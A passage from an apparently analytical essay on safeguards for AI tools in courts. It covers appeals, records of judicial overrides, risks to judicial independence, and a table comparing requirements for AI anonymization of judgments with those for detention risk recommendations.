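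The defendants' lawyers reported the errors in both withdrawn US orders, which is some evidence that parties are good at catching them. A tenant without a lawyer might not recognize a mistake in a summary of the law, but she would probably notice that her $500 payment was missing.

Appeal is the last protection for someone whose judge overlooked an error. It takes time and money, and it does not help people who do not know that anything went wrong. In Michigan, most of the fraud findings that software had made alone stood until a mass review reversed them, so the formal right to appeal had done little for the people accused.

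AI summaries of evidence may also weaken appeals. Appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact because she heard the witnesses and studied the exhibits. If she relied on an AI summary of the exhibits, there is less reason to defer to her. An appeal court that did not know about the summary would defer anyway, and one that read the same summary might also miss anything it left out. This is another reason to disclose summaries of evidence and to let appeal courts examine the original exhibits afresh.

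### Records of overrides and outcomes

Records can show whether human review makes any difference. If a court kept the tool's output and version, the judge's decision and what happened afterward, it could learn whether the judge ever departs from the software and whether her departures make the results better or worse. Angelova and colleagues needed data of this kind to find that few bail judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it.

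That research shows that records can expose weak overrides, but not that a court will improve by reading them. Many courts may not be collecting the information they would need to try this. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reports on a review of AI in the justice system which found that institutions measure efficiency but not whether the software helps people with legal problems.

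Tracking override rates takes staff time, but the main risk is to judicial independence, because a government could use the rates to put pressure on judges who disagree with its software. In 2019, France made it a crime to reuse judges' names to build statistical profiles of them individually. A court could reduce the risk by giving each judge her own figures in private and publishing only the totals, though this would make it harder for the public to identify a judge who approves everything.

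If a judge has to explain her decision in writing only when she overrides the tool, following it is easier. Requiring a short written reason for every decision would remove that incentive.

### Two tasks, two sets of requirements

Anonymizing a judgment and recommending detention both involve software that makes a suggestion and a judge who can reject it. A court could reasonably ask for the following:

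| Safeguard | Anonymizing a judgment | Recommending detention |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the task | Suggest edits to a finished judgment | Report a risk and the facts behind it, without issuing an order |
| Testing | Count the identifying details missed in past judgments | Compare scores with local outcomes, and repeat after any change in procedure |
| Training | How separate details can identify someone | What a probability means and which facts the score leaves out |
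| Checking | A person reads the whole text before publication | Staff and the defense check the criminal record before the hearing |
| Disclosure | A general public notice | Notice to every defendant concerned |
| Access | Parties see the edited text before publication | The defendant gets the score, the points and the facts |
| Appeal | A fast way to request a correction | A new hearing within days |
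| Records | Missed details that people report | Every recommendation, decision, reason and later outcome |

Anonymizing happens after the judge has decided, so it cannot change who wins, and the person checking it can see the whole problem on the page. But once a child's identity is online, a correction may come too late. The most valuable check is therefore the one before publication, and the parties are well placed to help with it. A mother will notice that her unusual job and the name of her small town identify her, which a judge who has never been there may miss.

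A detention recommendation can lead to someone losing a job or a home within days. Nobody can verify the estimated probability at the hearing, so the court has to test it beforehand, and if the person is jailed, the court may never learn that the estimate was wrong. The Philippine framework classes predictive AI as high-risk, and the EU's exemption for minor tasks would not cover software that profiles defendants. A two-month appeal is also of little use to someone who would have spent six weeks in jail awaiting trial, because he will have served the whole period before anyone reviews the estimate.
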